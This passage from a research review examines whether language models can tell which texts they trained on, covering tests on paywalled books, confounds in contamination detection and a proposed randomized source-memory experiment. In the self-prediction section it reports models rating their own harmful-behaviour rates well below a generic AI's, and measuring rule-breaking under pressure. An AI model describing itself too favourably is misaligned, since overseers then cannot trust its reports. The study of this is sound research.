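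*Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) applied the test to technical books from O'Reilly Media, which are mostly paywalled. On the paywalled parts of 24 books, GPT-4o had an AUC of 0.82, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 0.96. The smaller GPT-4o Mini scored 0.56, close to chance. GPT-4o scored only 0.64 on the free previews, which is odd if exposure explains the results, because free text should have had more chances to enter the training data. However, the interval for that score runs from 0.36 to 0.93, so the difference may be due to chance.

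A serious objection is that old and new books differ in more than whether a model trained on them. *FiMMIA* (2025) describes a simple check for such differences, which is whether a classifier can separate texts supposedly in the training data from texts outside it without using the language model. The classifier could do this for most of the recent test sets examined. *WildTrace* (2026) found apparent detection even when neither group of texts was in the training data, because the groups covered different subjects. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026), several methods for detecting whether a model had trained on test questions were right only a little over 60% of the time, partly because of such differences.

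Rosenblat and colleagues reply that a passage and its paraphrases share the same names, dates and ideas, so the age of a book should not help a model choose between them. They add that GPT-4o Mini has the same training cutoff as GPT-4o but did not show the effect. Both points help, but neither is conclusive, because a modern paraphrase may differ in style more from an old novel than from a recent one, and a larger model may be better at noticing the difference. The people in the 2024 test did not have this advantage with older books, but some of them were not native speakers and may have found the formal prose difficult. Two of the supposedly new O'Reilly books also turned out to be unsuitable as lures.

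These tests still give the best behavioural evidence that models are familiar with texts. A model cannot pick the right passage by giving a stock answer, and knowing that a text is famous does not help it tell a passage from a paraphrase. But preferring the original wording is not the same as reporting having read it, and the tests did not include yes-or-no questions to the same models about whether they had read the same passages.

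### Self-descriptions that would fit any model

A model could also answer from a general idea of what AI systems have read. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, looked for this kind of general answer in models' predictions of their own behaviour. They measured how often twelve models did things such as abandoning a correct answer under pressure or breaking a rule during a task. They then asked the models to predict these rates. A good prediction would have a high correlation with the measured rates across situations:

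| Who made the prediction, and about whom | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Model about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Model about itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Model about "capable AI agents in general", with the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Average of other models' predictions about themselves, with the exact questions | 0.35 |

A model's answers about itself matched its behaviour no better than its answers about AI in general. Other models' self-descriptions fitted its behaviour at least as well as its own did. The larger models predicted the behaviour of AI systems better, but were no better at identifying what was distinctive about themselves. The only reliable effect of asking in the first person was that models described themselves more favourably. When a high rate of a behaviour was harmful, they estimated their own rate at 15 percentage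 points below that of a generic AI agent.

Some evidence supports the other side. In *Looking Inward* (2024), models trained to predict their own behaviour predicted it better than other models trained on the same data. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) trained a Qwen model to begin its answers to 500 questions with randomly chosen words. The model then got better at predicting its first word, although it hadn't been trained to make that prediction. It may have only linked each question to its word, without any view of its own workings. Blandfort and Pawar also found that training a model on records of its behaviour improved some predictions, but the training changed the behaviour too, so the model was partly describing how it behaved before the training.

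None of this concerns training data, and a model could lack special knowledge of its own behaviour yet still recognise a text. But the comparison suggests a useful control, which is to ask a model both "Have you read this?" and "Would a typical AI model have read this?" If the answers are equally accurate, the first is no evidence of knowledge about that particular model.

The wording and format of a question can also prompt a learned answer. Šekrst asked chatbots about themselves without the special markers that normally surround a user's message. Most of their trained self-descriptions disappeared, and the models behaved much more like versions without assistant training. Removing the markers does not change what the weights retain from any text, so the result favours the stock-answer explanation for statements about consciousness and similar subjects. The test would be easy to repeat with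 questions about what a model has read.

### What nobody has tested directly

Several of the predictions have only indirect support. Researchers do not appear to have tested directly whether models' claims about where their training texts came from are right more often than chance. Experiments that teach a model to cite its sources instead measure what it can achieve with practice.

The other gaps are easier to fill. A researcher could ask a model about a famous book known to be missing from its training data, or show it an altered passage alone and then beside the original. A researcher could also have a model recite a text and then ask whether it has read that text. The answers would help distinguish between the three explanations, but none of these tests would show whether the model knew where it had encountered a text.

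### An experiment on claimed origins

A test of origins needs texts whose source nobody could guess, which random assignment can provide. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) have already done the most expensive part of such a test. They repeated a late training stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion weights, on 50 billion tokens. They randomly chose which document to include from each of 7,814 pairs matched for subject and difficulty.

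One exposure made a document more predictable on average, but rarely by enough to identify that document individually. The average effect was consistent enough that 13 pairs would usually be enough to tell whether the model had trained on a collection, given a similar model for comparison. 89% of the effect remained after the full post-training that turns the model into an assistant. So if such an assistant denies having read a document, it is probably not because post-training erased the trace.

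To turn this into a test of source memory, researchers could give every included document one of two invented website names, again by coin flip, and place the name in the text itself. The model could then learn the origin but not infer it from the subject. They should also train a second model with every coin flip reversed. Each document would be a member for one model and a non-member for the other, and any document that both models had seen under different names would have no correct name in common. (This requires a third group of documents that both models receive.)

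The reversed model would solve two problems. Researchers would compare the two models' answers about the same document, so differences between texts could not affect the comparison. Both models would also have been trained on the same near copies of that document, which are hard to rule out. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) found that models could complete passages even after researchers had removed the matching sequences from the training data.

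After ordinary post-training, with no practice in naming sources, each model would answer four questions in separate conversations:

| Question | Familiarity alone | Familiarity and source memory | Fame or a stock answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have you read this passage? | More yeses to members | More yeses to members | No difference |
| Which of these two have you read? | Better than chance | Better than chance | Chance |
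| Which website did you read it on? | Chance | Better than chance | Chance |
| Would a typical AI model have read it? | May also favour members | May also favour members | No difference |

The last question would show whether the model uses a familiarity signal as evidence about itself or only as a sign that a text is widely available. If its answers favour members as strongly as its answers to the first question do, the model is probably using the signal as a sign of fame.

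Each website name is the right answer half of the time, so a model that remembers the source of a fraction d of the documents and otherwise guesses will be right for a fraction (1 + d)/2, even if it always guesses the same website. With 7,814 documents, a score of 51.1% would be two standard errors above chance and would correspond to remembering the source of about 2% of them. With the same number of pairs, the yes-or-no answers would also reveal a very weak familiarity signal, since a difference of 1.6 percentage points would reach two standard errors.

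Researchers should also vary the number of exposures, from one to perhaps sixteen. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) treats membership as a dose by counting how often each sentence occurs in two public collections. Varying the dose would test whether source memory accompanies strong memory, as the single-strength account of human recognition implies. If recognition improved steadily but accuracy in choosing the website stayed at 50%, the model would have familiarity without recollection at every strength tested.

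Tests that put a website name in the text cover only one kind of detail. A harder test would leave the names out and ask whether a document came early or late in training. *Fresh in Memory* showed that models can learn, with practice, to answer such questions about invented names, so the harder test would have to withhold that practice. It should also show the model some early documents more often than late ones, to check whether the model mistakes documents it saw often for ones it saw recently.

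If a model with a billion weights failed, a larger one might still succeed, and small models may answer questions about themselves poorly for reasons unrelated to memory. It would therefore be worth training a copy of the model to name the website each document came from, using some of the documents, and testing it on the rest. If the copy succeeded where the original failed, the weights would contain information about the documents' origins that the original does not use in its ordinary answers.
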